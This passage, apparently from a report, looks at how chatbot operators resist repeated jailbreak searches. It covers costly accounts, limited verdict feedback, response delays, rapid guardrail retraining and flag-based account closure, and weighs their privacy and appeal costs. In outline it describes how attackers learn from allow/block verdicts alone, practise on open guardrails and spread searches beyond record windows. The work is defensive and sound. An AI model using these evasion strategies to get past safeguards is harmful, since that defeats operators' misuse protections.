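Sun and colleagues conclude that operators need a way to link identities or to make new ones harder to create. If most honest users have long-standing accounts, an operator can treat new accounts more strictly with little effect on everyone else. This works only if each new account costs money or takes time to establish, because an attacker with unlimited free accounts can keep retrying.

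### Slower or less informative feedback

An operator can also reveal less in each response. Hiding scores and explanations helps, but attackers can still learn from the verdict alone. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, an attacker who learned only from "allow" and "block" verdicts succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who used a fixed approach. UK AISI's attack also needed only the verdict. An operator can mislead attackers by giving a false answer instead of a refusal, but this carries the risks to honest users described earlier.

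The operator can also delay each response. If an attacker's search takes 5,000 rounds, each of which depends on the result of the one before, a delay of one second per round adds 83 minutes, while a delay of one hour adds about 208 days. No chatbot operator could make every user wait an hour, and if only suspicious queries were delayed, the attacker could tell which ones had been flagged. Even short waits annoy users, because they expect an answer to start almost immediately.

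Operators can choose when to penalise an account. If they close it a day after flagging its queries, the attacker can't easily tell which queries led to the closure. But the attacker keeps access in the meantime, so a delay suits an operator investigating a campaign better than one who needs to stop a dangerous answer.

### Retraining on newly seen attacks

Once an operator has found a jailbreak, it can retrain the guardrail to block similar ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples this takes. They used six known types of attack on three language models, each guarded by Llama Guard 2. For each type, they gave the observed examples to another language model, which wrote 1,000 imitations that asked for other kinds of harmful content. They then trained the guardrail on these imitations and harmless queries.

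Retraining the guardrail on one observed example of each type of attack cut the attack success rate by 99.6%. On new variants, such as a request in a different code, the rate fell by 93.6%. The researchers set the threshold to keep the overall refusal rate steady, and refusals of ordinary chatbot queries rose only slightly. A simpler defence, which searched for telltale patterns of characters, also did well on the observed attacks but much worse on new variants. Generating more imitations of each example improved the retrained guardrail greatly, while using a more capable model to write them helped less.

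The researchers chose the new variants in advance, so these figures are weak evidence of how the retrained guardrail would hold up against someone who studies it and keeps searching. UK AISI warns that better classifiers alone may not stop its attack, because the attack is a general search method that can look for a new weakness after each repair. Retraining still forces the attacker to search again. If an operator closes each jailbreak within a day, an attacker who needs answers for months must find a new jailbreak every day, but the repair may come too late to stop someone who needs only one answer.

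Rapid response also requires the operator to notice the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check can recognise harmful answers after users have received them, but an attack that this check misses produces no example to train on. A quick fix can inconvenience honest users, as when Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 led to more false positives in routine coding.

### What developers report doing

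Developers publish little about the rules they use to close accounts, since attackers could plan around them. Anthropic says one of Fable 5's protections is analysing patterns of misuse after the fact. Brown and colleagues describe an earlier case, from 2025, in which hackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets and split the work into tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

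Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. The company says it used each case to strengthen its safeguards and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Apart from one distillation case, none involved its Fable or Mythos models. The company chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show what share of attackers it catches.

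Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Distillers need many answers, so blocking most of them defeats much of the purpose. The same percentage reduction would protect far less against an attacker who wants instructions for one weapon, because that attacker could succeed with a tiny fraction of the answers.

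### Practice elsewhere, privacy and innocent users

Attackers can avoid the operator's records by practising on open models and guardrails. Debenedetti and colleagues note that an attack prepared entirely on another model raises no flags on the target while it is being developed, but has limited success because it isn't fitted to the target. An attacker can also practise privately first and then make a few adjustments on the real system. A flag limit is therefore most useful when the operator's guardrail is private and differs from those anyone can download.

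Keeping records for longer catches slower attacks but means the operator must store more data about every user. If records last 30 days, the period for which Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5, an attacker can spread the search over several months and start each month with a clean history. Keeping only a user's 30 most suspicious prompts, as in the 2025 benchmark, would reduce the amount of data stored, but those prompts may be among the most private, such as questions about drugs or a medical condition.

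Identity checks make new accounts harder to get and also end anonymity. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the research and consulting company Forrester expects the checks to deter hackers and make it easier to connect a user's activity. It also expects Anthropic to lose some users who dislike the checks, and to have to defend its privacy promises and show that its appeals process is fair to a very large number of people.

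Appeals matter because even rare mistakes affect many people. If a million harmless users each sent 1,000 queries at the average flag rate of 0.05%, a three-flag rule would close about 14,000 accounts. A ten-flag rule would close almost none of these, but it could close more than half the accounts of security engineers whose queries are flagged 1% of the time. Identity checks could help those engineers if the operator also verified their profession and gave them a higher limit. The operator would then have to watch for attackers who steal or borrow a verified account.
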